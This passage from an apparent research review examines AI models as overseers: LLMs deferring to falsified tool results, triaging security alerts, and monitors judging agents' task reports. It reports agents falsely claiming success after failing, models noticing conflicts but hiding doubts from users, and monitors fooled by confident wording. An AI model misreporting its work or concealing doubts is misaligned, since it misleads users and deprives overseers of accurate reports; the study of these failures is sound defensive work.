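The aid used the same 25 indicators that participants could see, so its 67% figure added no new evidence. Its four good forecasts were some reason to trust how it weighed the indicators, but participants who rejected its advice were interpreting the same data differently. The experiment therefore tested deference more than the use of outside knowledge. No group received the same advice from a human expert, who might have been just as persuasive.

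Seeing the aid fail made people less likely to follow a false warning. But the fifth crisis never included a true warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would also have dismissed a real attack, as the Enbridge staff dismissed a real leak. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and ten runs per condition give only a rough estimate for each model. Both models are also long out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

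The answers from all five crises also indicate how each group weighed a mistaken launch against a failure to strike first. People and GPT-4 tended to launch once they put the chance of attack above about 61%, and GPT-3.5 above about 54%. Under the threshold formula used earlier, launching at 61% means treating a mistaken nuclear strike as only about 1.6 times as bad as failing to strike first. An overseer with such a low threshold is dangerous even if it judges the evidence well.

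### False results from ordinary tools

Two early studies of how models handle faulty evidence appeared in 2024. ClashEval tested whether models gave up correct answers when a document contradicted them, and *Tools Fail* gave models a deliberately broken calculator. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models with three tools: web search for factual questions, a second AI model for summarizing documents, and code execution for arithmetic. The researchers took genuine tool results and changed only the part that the answer depended on.

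The table shows how often, on average, the 14 models used the false content in their final answers. The last column covers only questions that a model could answer correctly without the tool.

| Tool | What was false | Used the false content | Used it despite knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | An invented name or implausible number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
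| Web search | The answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| AI summary | A main claim, replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| AI summary | An extra claim, added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code | A number wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code | A number wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Some of this deference was reasonable. Suppose a model does a certain kind of arithmetic correctly 93% of the time, and a code tool is wrong once in 1,000 uses. If the two disagree, there is only about a 1% chance that the tool is wrong. A sensible overseer would accept the tool's figure when the difference is small. This argument is much weaker when the tool's answer is 50 times too large, because a rough estimate should rule out that answer.

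Deferring to a tool is also harder to defend when the fact is well known. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tool, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading falsified search results.

Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four more capable models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. When a plausible false answer appeared in the search results, each model used it about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, the models used it 33% to 40% of the time. These figures are imprecise, especially for Sonnet 5, whose true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 55%.

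Planted errors may be more persuasive than the ones tools make naturally. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that use tools to answer questions about images. When an agent already had the right answer and a tool made a natural error, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This figure is rough because another AI model judged which tool outputs were wrong, and two rounds of its judgments disagreed on 35% of the cases.

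### Noticing a conflict and giving way

A model can adopt a false result without detecting a problem, or detect a conflict and adopt the result anyway. Yang and colleagues looked for the second pattern in the reasoning that some models write before answering. In the runs where two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct number 64% to 73% of the time. The correct number is stronger evidence that the models detected the error, because mentions of a "conflict" included remarks about rounding.

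The models seldom told users about these doubts. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of final answers that used false content warned the user about it. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave most of those warnings, and the figure was 1.5% without it. The commander of USS Sides similarly kept a correct judgment to himself.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, found the same problem with false documents. They chose 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that five recent models could each answer correctly at least 80% of the time, and had an AI model write documents arguing for a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, the models usually followed the document and pointed out the conflict in only about a third of their responses. Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

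Models that pointed out the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. This doesn't prove that requiring a model to report conflicts would help it resist false claims, since an obvious falsehood makes a model more likely both to point out the conflict and to keep the right answer. In a second test, Luo and colleagues asked the models to use the documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which a human reader is also least likely to catch.

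Agents are much better at recognizing a failure when the tool reports it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced a single fault into agents' work on 24 tasks, such as booking travel. Agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. A confident false alert is more like the wrong value, because the system that produced it reports no fault.

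More reasoning did not solve this problem. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they were no more likely to complete the task. But Yang and colleagues found that reasoning made two Qwen models less likely to accept plausible false results from each of the three tools. The effect may depend on the model family and on whether the agent is answering one question or carrying out a long plan.

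### Stated confidence and apparent authority

Six models gave too little weight to reliability scores in a test by Yang and colleagues, who attached the scores to false search results and instructed the models to take them into account. The models used the false answer 71.5% of the time when the score was 0.10, meaning the source was usually wrong, and 73.7% of the time when it was 0.95. Replacing the numbers with words had a slightly larger effect, with the models using the false answer 70.3% of the time for "Low" and 74.9% for "High".

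The models therefore treated a source labeled as right 10% of the time almost the same as one labeled as right 95% of the time. This suggests that attaching an honest confidence figure to each alert would do little to control how much a model defers to it. A high figure also did little extra harm, because the models were already following most of the false results.

Naming the source made little difference either. The same six models used the false answer 72.2% of the time when a label attributed it to Reuters and 72.0% when it named Reddit. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 13 models followed a consistent ranking of sources when two of them contradicted each other. Both results can hold, since a model may rank one source above another without ranking its own knowledge above either. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference, a form of double counting.

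The wording of a claim can also affect whether models accept it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented false statements in 19 styles to 18 fairly small open models. Formal language, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to an authority were especially persuasive. Hedges such as "might" made claims less persuasive. Larger models were generally harder to persuade. Alerts usually come in the more persuasive style, with official wording and no hedging.

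In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, six models used a false calculation 40.2% of the time when it came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same number. This looks like automation bias, although the instructions had also told the models to use the code tool, which may have discouraged them from replacing its answer with their own. With search results, models were about equally likely to accept a false answer from the tool or the user.

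A model's stated trust in machines may not predict what it will do. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compared models' stated trust with their choices of whom to rely on after seeing past performance, and the two did not match. An organization that wants to use a model as an overseer should test it on actual false alerts.

Higher stakes did not reliably make models more careful. In Luo and colleagues' realistic tasks, only Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were less willing to carry out a request based on a false document when the result would reach the public with official authority. Sonnet 5 tended to refuse the task, while GPT-5.4 tended to do it and correct the false claim. For overseeing alerts, correcting the claim is usually more useful than refusing, which may leave people without a decision or an explanation.

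### When the model's doubt is mistaken

A model that questions everything would catch many false alerts but also dismiss true ones. Kraishan's agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly. They were only about 2.2 times as likely to object to a plausible wrong value as to a correct one. If one result in ten is wrong, an objection raises the chance of an error from 10% to about 20%. That is enough to justify checking the result again, but far too weak a reason to dismiss a serious alert.

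Luo and colleagues' models also occasionally objected to documents written to support the correct answer, though some of those documents may have contained other mistakes. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines the same risk in models that grade answers against a supplied key, which can grade wrongly when the key conflicts with the answer they would otherwise give. An overseer that did the same could reject an accurate report of something unprecedented.

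Rejecting bad evidence helps only if the model has something better to use. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave older models questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o scored 65.8 with accurate search results, 52.7 with no results and 2.8 when every result was misleading. It would have done far better by ignoring the misleading results. But Llama 3.1 scored only 2.9 without search results, so ignoring misleading ones would have helped it very little.

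An overseer of alerts is often closer to Llama's position. A model may recognize from general knowledge that an alert is odd, but it can't work out from that knowledge what is happening in the building or on the radar. Models in Zhang and colleagues' tests recovered when accurate evidence followed an early false result. One scored 39.1 in that case, compared with 4.7 when the misleading evidence continued. An overseer who doubts an alert will often gain more from obtaining a new source than from reaching a verdict from memory.

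### Prompts and training

The simplest remedy, telling the model to be more careful, has had mixed results. In *Tools Fail*, a short warning that the tool might be wrong helped models catch errors when they judged a single output. Kraishan told two models to check every result during a longer task, but the instruction made no difference to how often they noticed a wrong value.

Yang and colleagues tried a more specific instruction, telling six models to compare search results with what they already knew. This reduced the models' use of false answers from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also reduced their accuracy with genuine results from 94.2% to 90.9%. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the instruction does more good than harm only when at least 30% of search results are false, even assuming that every false answer avoided becomes a correct one. If accepting a false result is ten times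 as harmful as rejecting a true one, the threshold drops to about 4%. Most search engines are unlikely to return false results 30% of the time, but the second scenario might be realistic in some high-risk uses.

Instructing agents to verify suspicious results with further tool calls offered a better trade-off. It reduced the use of false search answers to 70.0% without lowering accuracy on genuine ones, and cut the use of false calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%. The gain was probably limited because the agents had no independent way to check the results. Within a given problem, the code tool altered every number by the same factor, so rerunning a calculation would only repeat the error. Asking the tool to print the number 1 would have been a good active test, because a faulty tool would have returned a different number.

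Another remedy is to require a decision before showing the machine's recommendation, which research has found makes people rely on the machine less. *Trusting the Tool* adapts this for models that audit software. If an overseer can see the original evidence, recording its first answer would also show when it later defers to the machine. A supervisor could then ask why the model changed its answer, which would have been useful with GPT-3.5's misleading explanations.

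Training has worked well for tool failures that produce explicit errors. Kraishan describes PALADIN, a method that trains agents on examples of tools returning errors. With this training, agents recovered from about 90% of failures, up from about 24%. Training agents to handle plausible but false results has been much harder.

Yang and colleagues tried several standard training methods on open models, using false search results. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor a response that resists a false result over one that accepts it, was the most consistent. It reduced the use of false answers in all three models, but only slightly. The largest reduction was from 83.1% to 78.4%, and that model's accuracy with genuine results fell from 92.8% to 91.1%.

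The other methods did worse. Training models to imitate successful examples, including examples of resisting false results, lowered all three models' accuracy with genuine results and made two of them use false answers more often. Rewarding correct answers, whether the search results were true or false, mostly preserved accuracy but reduced the use of false answers in only one model. Larger training runs might produce better results, since these experiments used fairly small amounts of data and compute by the standards of a major AI company.

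The models' internal activity suggests that better methods are possible. Yang and colleagues trained simple detectors on the activity of three models just after the code tool returned a result. The detectors almost perfectly separated true results from false ones, even though the models often accepted both. The researchers then adjusted this activity directly to make the models more skeptical. At a moderate setting, one model used fewer false results and answered more questions correctly, with no loss of accuracy when the tool was right. At the strongest setting, all three models used fewer false results but made more mistakes when the tool was working properly.

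## AI models that close security alerts using added context

Staff in a company's security operations center (SOC) have much the same job as missile-warning officers, but with far more alerts. Automated detectors search records of logins, running programs and network traffic for suspicious patterns. Analysts then triage the alerts, closing some and passing the rest on for investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) puts the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are real break-ins.

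Many of these alerts are "benign triggers." The detector has correctly recognized a pattern, but the activity is legitimate at that company, and an analyst can find that out only by checking local facts. For example, an engineer who uses emergency access at 3 a.m. looks like an intruder until the analyst learns that a server has failed and finds the engineer on the on-call roster.

Vendors now advertise AI agents that investigate security alerts from start to finish, according to *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage. Researchers can measure how well a model does this because it makes hundreds of decisions and because they can plant attacks themselves, so they know which alerts are real. The main danger is that a model wrongly closes an alert, which may then get no further review. *CORTEX* cites the data breach at the retailer Target, where a vendor's product had raised alerts but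 staff were overwhelmed by irrelevant ones.

### A simulated company with planted attacks

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested AI triage in a simulated company modeled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The company has 200 people, 343 managed computers and 166 servers, and produces about 415,000 records a day. Canale planted 26 types of attack, such as a login from Zurich followed 40 minutes later by one from São Paulo. The simulator also generates innocent activity that resembles an attack, including nightly backups and engineers responding to an outage.

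Individual detectors raise far too many alerts for anyone to read, so a second stage combines their signals into a risk score for each person, device or service. Each new signal raises the score r as follows:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), where w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here s is the signal's strength and f is how many times a day its rule fires. A signal with a strength of 0.9 keeps almost all of its weight if its rule hardly ever fires, but its weight falls to 0.09 if the rule fires 90 times a day. The discount is similar to a likelihood ratio, because a pattern that turns up constantly on ordinary days is weak evidence of an attack. Compared with a milder discount, it cut false alarms from 290 a day to 30, and the system still detected about 62% of attacks. The score halves every six hours. The system raises an alert when the score reaches 0.7 and either two different signals contributed or one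 had a weight of at least 0.5.

Canale found that the scores were useful for ranking alerts but poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of attack. The formula also treats signals as independent, so two signals weighted 0.5 each produce a score of 0.75 even if the same event caused both.

The language model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and facts from the company's identity tables. For a person, the tables list role, team, usual working hours and whether the person is on call. For a device, they show whether it is in the company's inventory. For a service, they list the other services it normally contacts. The model labels the alert "malicious," "benign" or "needs review" and gives a confidence score. A "benign" label with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert.

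Only part of this context is outside knowledge. Some detection rules had already used the inventory and the on-call schedule, so a model that treated information from either as a new reason to doubt an alert would be counting it twice. A person's role and team seem to have been new information.

### What the models closed

Canale tried two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the more capable Gemini 4, on a two-day simulation with 73 attacks. The detectors raised at least one alert for 39 of them. Both models closed about 90% of the false alarms. But Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%), and Flash-Lite did so for 17 (44%).

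The table also includes two variations. In one, Flash-Lite worked without the identity tables. In the other, each model worked as an agent that looked up records itself instead of reading a prepared file.

| Who decides | False alarms per day | Attacks with an alert still open |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 53% |
| Flash-Lite without tables | About 2.7 | 21% |
| Flash-Lite with tables | 2.7 | 30% |
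| Flash-Lite as an agent | 18.7 | 47% |
| Gemini 4 with tables | 3.3 | 37% |
| Gemini 4 as an agent | 9.3 | 41% |

Canale counts lost attacks as well as closed alerts because one attack can set off several alerts. If a model closes one of them and leaves another open, an analyst can still find the attack. Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, and Flash-Lite closed 31.

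These figures suggest that a model's "benign" verdict is only weak evidence that an alert is false. Gemini 4 gave that verdict about 2.5 times as often for false alarms as for true alerts, and Flash-Lite about 1.7 times as often. The ratios were similar for the radiologists who cleared patients after eight algorithms had flagged a collapsed lung.

A company that tracked only the percentage of closures that were correct could easily miss the problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 alerts are true and a model performs as Gemini 4 did here. It would close about 8,900 false alarms and 36 true alerts, so 99.6% of its closures would be correct, but it would have dismissed more than a third of the true alerts.

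Like the pipeline staff at Enbridge, both models had genuine evidence and accepted a harmless explanation for it. Every event the models cited was in the file, and in real attacks more than half of the events they cited belonged to the attack.

### Looking up more facts

Without the identity tables, Flash-Lite missed about seven more attacks and let through about the same number of false alarms. Context therefore helps confirm alerts as well as dismiss them. A midnight login is more suspicious if records show that the person normally works office hours and is not on call. This comparison used only one model and one two-day simulation, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Context can also be false, particularly if an intruder has altered the records.

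When the models investigated for themselves, they missed fewer attacks, at least partly because they closed fewer alerts of every kind. Flash-Lite's false alarms rose almost sevenfold. Gemini 4 closed 39% of the attack alerts it saw (18 of 46) when it worked as an agent, compared with 36% when it read the prepared file. It still missed fewer attacks as an agent because more of them had another alert open.

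An agent that looks up records also has to interpret searches that find nothing. Tsegai and colleagues studied this with four days of recorded activity from a test network, during which an attacker had scanned a web server and tried to gain control of it. They gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, and let the agents search the surrounding records. They tested five common designs, including one that searched step by step, one that took a majority vote of several investigations, and one that reviewed its own answer. All five used the same model and missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

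When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five designs each closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. They treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, as the Enbridge manager had done with the lack of phone calls.

Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate overall. The self-reviewing design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Another design, which wrote itself a list of checking questions, corrected 25 and got 132 wrong that had been right. According to Tsegai and colleagues, these reviews often reinterpreted the evidence the agent already had instead of gathering more.

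They then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it in a separate context, and a third judges between them. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst, and can order another round of searches. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs.

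That improvement may not carry over to other networks. The researchers designed the new system after studying failures on the same alerts. The benchmark also allows a shortcut, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed instruction to pass on every alert from those rules would have missed 2% of the attack alerts and passed on no harmless ones. The study is better evidence of how agents misuse an empty search than of how well the new design would protect a company.

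### Limiting in advance what a model may close

Canale's remedy was a fixed policy that takes some decisions away from the model. The first version let the model close an alert only if the risk score was below 0.9 and the model's stated confidence was at least 0.9. With Flash-Lite, this recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks and let through 4.6 more false alarms a day.

The full design also improves the alerts before they reach the model. Its detection rules exempt activity that is normal at the company, and suspicious activity on one entity raises the risk scores of linked entities, such as a server and the person logged in to it. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. Gemini 4 reviews the rest and can close an alert only with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

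Canale ran this design on three simulated versions of the company, including the two-day simulation from the earlier tests. The detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of those found, 102 would reach an analyst regardless of the model's verdict, and the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

After fixing the design, Canale generated three new worlds. False alarms again fell to 5.8 a day, this time from 20.0, but Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it. The earlier perfect score was not strong evidence of safety, because a model that loses one attack in nine would have about a 5% chance of losing none out of 25. Across all six worlds, Gemini 4 lost 4 of 48, or about 8%.

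The policy's limits helped, since Gemini 4 lost four attacks when Canale removed them in the first three worlds, but the improved detection stage made a larger difference. In one world, Gemini 4 kept alerts open for 37% of attacks with the original detection stage and 67% with the improved one. It let through 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. Spreading risk between linked entities produced several alerts for many attacks. In the first three worlds, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained traces of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert open.

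Those extra alerts meant more work for analysts, who still received about 124 a day after Gemini 4's closures, compared with 162 without the model. Neither the policy nor the model could help with attacks that raised no alert. In the first three worlds, the system detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had in mind when tuning the rules, but only 17% of attacks of types written later.

### Rewards that favor closing

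A company may want a small model that it can run on its own computers, so that it doesn't have to send its security records elsewhere. Canale trained one, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, on 1,208 simulated alerts with known answers. The model first learned to imitate correct answers (supervised training). It then tried several answers to each alert, and training favored the ones that earned the highest reward (reinforcement learning).

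When training included every attack type, the share of attack alerts the model wrongly closed fell from 84% before training to 27% after supervised training, then to 16% after reinforcement learning. Flash-Lite wrongly closed 45% of the same alerts.

The results were very different for unfamiliar attacks. Canale repeated the training without the ten attack types written later and tested the model on 83 alerts from four of them. After one round of supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of these alerts. Canale then ran reinforcement learning on the resulting model six times, with some changes to the method, and the share wrongly closed rose every time, to between 43% and 86%. For familiar attacks, it rose from 11% to between 14% and 34%. A second round of supervised training instead of reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures to 13% for unfamiliar attacks and 2% for familiar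 ones.

The rewards offer a possible explanation. Apart from smaller terms for citing the right events, they were:

| Model's answer | If the alert is false | If the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (close) | +1 | −1 |
| Needs review | 0 | +0.5 |
| Malicious | −0.5 | +1 |

Let p be the chance that the attack is real. Closing the alert earns (1 − p) − p on average, or 1 − 2p, and sending it for review earns 0.5p. Closing therefore pays more whenever

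1 − 2p > 0.5p, or equivalently p < 0.4

A model that learned these rewards perfectly would close an alert it estimated had a 39% chance of being a real attack. By the cost threshold explained earlier, the rewards make a missed attack only 1.5 times as bad as a needless review, a ratio few security managers would choose.

Canale offers this as a hypothesis. If reinforcement learning taught the model to follow these incentives, the damage would be greatest on unfamiliar attacks, to which the model probably assigns a low chance. The model's answers don't show that chance because they all state a confidence of 0.9, which the model copied from the supervised examples, where every example used that number.

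Canale tested the idea by making the penalty for closing a real attack five times as large, which lowers the break-even point from 40% to about 15%. Wrongful closures of unfamiliar attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose slightly, from 68% to 70%, in the other. The test is less decisive than it seems because the training method compares eight answers to the same alert and rescales their rewards by how widely they vary. If seven answers recommend review and one closes a real attack, the rescaled penalty for that closure is the same whether the original was 1 or 5.

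The effect on unfamiliar attacks also comes largely from one type of attack. Of the 83 alerts, 56 involved emergency access with no incident to justify it, and the model closed between 41 and 55 of these in the original three reinforcement runs. Whatever the cause, Canale's advice to test over several runs on attack types left out of training is sound.

The constant confidence of 0.9 also disabled part of the safety policy, because every closure met the confidence requirement. In the full system on the first three worlds, a model with one round of supervised training missed 15 of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it. A model with two rounds missed none, but let through 10.2 false alarms a day. Canale recommends calculating confidence separately, for instance from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, and checking it against past alerts.

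### From the simulator to real warnings

Canale, the study's only author, wrote the attacks and built the detectors and the simulator, though the code and results are public. The simulated company has unusually good records, because every system produces logs and the identity tables are complete unless Canale removes them for a test. Without the device inventory, the system can't connect a laptop to its owner, and one version of the detection stage raised 64% more false alarms. The two-day simulations contained about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than a real company would face.

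The detectors did much worse on real records. Canale ran them on 58 days of login data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a test team had staged attacks. With only one kind of log and no identity tables, the detectors found the team's activity just once within a limit of 100 false alarms a day. The test covered only the detectors, so it doesn't show how well a language model would judge real security alerts.

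Software companies have a similar problem that is easier to study with real data. The scanners they use to find bugs in code often warn of errors that can't happen. For example, a scanner may report that a program could divide by zero, even though an earlier check prevents it. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 scanner warnings from the advertising software of Tencent, a Chinese internet company. Reviewers had found that 328 were false and 105 pointed to real bugs. Each warning took 10 to 20 minutes to review.

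With a simple prompt, four older models dismissed 26% to 52% of the false warnings and 16% to 38% of the real bugs. The best method also used a separate tool to work out from the code which conditions must hold for the program to reach the suspect line, and gave those conditions to the models. The models then dismissed 94% to 98% of the false warnings and 12% to 25% of the real bugs. This made them 4 to 8 times as likely to dismiss a false warning as a real bug, up from at most 1.8 times with the simple prompt.

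Even so, the models caught up to 88% of the bugs, just short of the 90% that Du and colleagues say companies expect. The researchers suggest a model could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of human review. The models' explanations also cut the time a person needed to check a warning from about 10 minutes to 3.

The scanner could have analyzed more of the surrounding code, so that code is not outside knowledge in the way an on-call roster is. The Tencent result mainly shows the value of reading the code more thoroughly. It may still indicate what to expect from context that relates directly to whether an alert is true.

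### Letting a stricter program make the decision

Dismissing a warning about a bug is much harder than confirming it, because dismissal requires showing that no possible input can cause the error, while confirmation takes only one example of the program going wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the language model's role. It uses 200 warnings about Android, including 40 confirmed bugs, to compare systems in which a language model makes the final decision with one in which the model only supplies context.

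In one system, the model writes a short test program that reproduces the conditions around the suspect code. An analysis tool then checks whether the error could occur for any permitted input. The system dismisses the warning only if the tool rules the error out and the test program passes a separate set of checks. These checks are needed because a model can hide a bug by making a reasonable assumption. In one case, the code rejected any number above 16 but accepted a huge negative number, which the computer later converted into 17. A test program that tried only the numbers from 0 to 16 would have missed the bug.

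With GPT-5.5 supplying the context, this system dismissed 102 of the 160 false warnings and none of the 40 bugs. With three other models, it also dismissed no bugs, but it dismissed fewer false warnings. When GPT-5.5 made the decisions itself in three other systems, it dismissed up to 127 false warnings but also 11 to 18 of the bugs. Telling it to be especially careful not to dismiss bugs only reduced the number it dismissed from 18 to 11. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 the tool's findings and let it make the final decision, it dismissed four bugs that the tool had kept.

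The table compares the shares of false alerts and of true alerts that each arrangement dismissed. The alerts differ in kind and difficulty from study to study, so comparisons are safest within a study.

| Study | Who decides | False alerts dismissed | True alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale | Flash-Lite or Gemini 4, with identity tables | 90–92% | 36–53% |
| Du and colleagues | Four models, simple prompt | 26–52% | 16–38% |
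| Du and colleagues | Four models, with program conditions | 94–98% | 12–25% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in three systems | 77–79% | 28–45% |
| Li and colleagues | Analysis tool, with context from GPT-5.5 | 64% | 0% |

Security teams can borrow only part of this arrangement. An analysis tool can rule out a particular error in code, but no tool can prove that an engineer had an honest reason for using emergency access. A company can still require a specific, checkable fact before anything closes the alert, such as an open incident that names the same server. The language model would find the incident, and an ordinary program would confirm that it exists and that the times match.

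### Local rules that go out of date

A well-chosen rule can stop working when the company changes. An alert about a known hostile address deserves attention until the company blocks that address, and can usually be closed afterward. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) argue that general-purpose models can't make such decisions reliably because they lack each organization's priorities, past decisions and tolerance for risk. Their system has a language model write triage instructions from an organization's past alerts and revise them repeatedly. It accepts only instructions that catch every threat in those alerts. If no instructions pass this test, it leaves every alert to people.

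Chen and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of real alert from a large company. For each kind, they developed the instructions on 100 alerts and applied them to 150 later ones. The instructions caught every threat in three of the four later sets but only 81% in the fourth. One of these sets contained just five threats, so a perfect score there would mean little. The researchers treated the analysts' own decisions as the correct answers, so a threat the analysts had wrongly dismissed would count as harmless.

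The system is designed so that, once it is in use, people review a sample of the alerts it has closed. If they find even one real threat, the system writes new instructions from recent alerts. Without this review, the company would have no record of the threats the system missed. But a small sample will seldom include a rare error. If one in 1,000 closed alerts is a real threat, a reviewer who checks 100 has only about a 10% chance of finding one.

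## AI monitors that check an agent's report against the world

Most of the machine outputs discussed so far were warnings, but an AI agent that changes a booking or reorganizes files usually ends by reporting that the task is done. If the task has failed and everyone believes the report, the result is a miss. Developers therefore often have a second AI model, called a monitor, check the agent's work.

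Many monitors read only the agent's own record, which contains its messages, its tool calls and the results that came back. If the agent never checked whether a payment went through, the record won't show whether it did. The monitor also can't see the actual state of the files, the database or the account. Checking that state resembles what NORAD's officers did when they checked the sensors behind their warning screens.

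### Agents that claim success after failing

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it false success when an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it has not. Advani studied recorded runs from two test settings where a program inspects the final state of the system, so an agent can't pass just by claiming success.

In the customer-service setting, agents from eight model families handled 9,876 requests from simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They failed 1,730 times. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. About 36% were false successes and 44% were honest failures, in which the agent said it could not finish or passed the customer to a human. The rest were ambiguous. A human reviewer agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

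False successes made up 45% of failures at the airline and 47% at the retailer, but only 3% at the telecom company. Their share also ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasoned at length before answering, but it tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

In the other setting, older models, including GPT-4o, attempted errands in email, payment and shopping apps. These agents recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. Advani analyzed 1,879 failed runs and found that the agents had recorded "success" in 75.8% of them. The count excludes runs that ended without a verdict, as well as two agent designs that never reported failure.

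These figures are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a claim of success is false. Advani's counts allow a rough estimate. In the customer-service runs, about 7% of success claims were false, assuming every successful run ended with such a claim. In the errands, the two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times and were wrong 71% of the time. A monitor calibrated to the customer-service rate would accept far too many false claims in the errands.

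The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer acted as an outside check. The customer could also see whether the problem was fixed, which made a false claim harder to sustain. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. The figure is based on 15 false successes, and telecom tasks differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways.

### Why reading the record was not enough

Advani asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The judges worked under several sets of instructions, including a checklist and a version with the agent's final message removed. Some also received the full specification of the correct outcome. A judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65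 under any instructions, though current models may do better.

Confident wording seems to have misled the monitors. They rated failure as much more likely when an agent admitted a problem than when it falsely claimed success, although the agents had failed in both cases.

A simple text classifier scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. It counts words and word pairs and learns from labeled runs which ones tend to accompany false success. The judges had no labeled examples and relied on general patterns of what finished work looks like. But the classifier's advantage depends partly on training and testing in the same domain. Its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse.

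One of Advani's comparisons exaggerates the classifier's advantage over the best judge. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. But the published rates imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have found only about 22% of the false successes. Measured by likelihood ratios, which account for this difference, a flag from the classifier multiplied the odds of false success by about 13, and a flag from the judge by about 1.7.

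The results from the errands are even less informative, because every run in that test had failed. The classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but a judge that correctly labelled every run a failure would have scored 0.5.

The classifier also depends on text that the agent writes. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last messages of 50 honest failures to claim success, which made all 50 false successes by definition. The classifier gave only 10 of them a more than 50% probability of being false successes.

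### Checking one refund

In one of Advani's examples, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to their card. The airline's database has no record of this. A monitor reading the conversation sees a request, some activity and a polite confirmation. To check the claim, it would take the reservation number from the customer's request, open the reservation, and search the payment system for the $686 refund.

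If the search finds no refund, the strength of that evidence depends on how quickly genuine refunds appear. Suppose 98% of them appear within an hour and falsely claimed ones never do. An empty result after an hour is then 50 times as likely if the claim is false, which raises the chance that the claim is false from the 7% base rate to about 79%. If only half of genuine refunds appear within an hour, the chance rises to 13%. A monitor that treated every empty search as proof of a false claim would make the reverse of the security agents' mistake.

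At 79%, the monitor should reopen the case but not issue another $686, because there is still about a one in five chance that the customer would receive the money twice. Waiting a day and searching again would settle the question with little downside.

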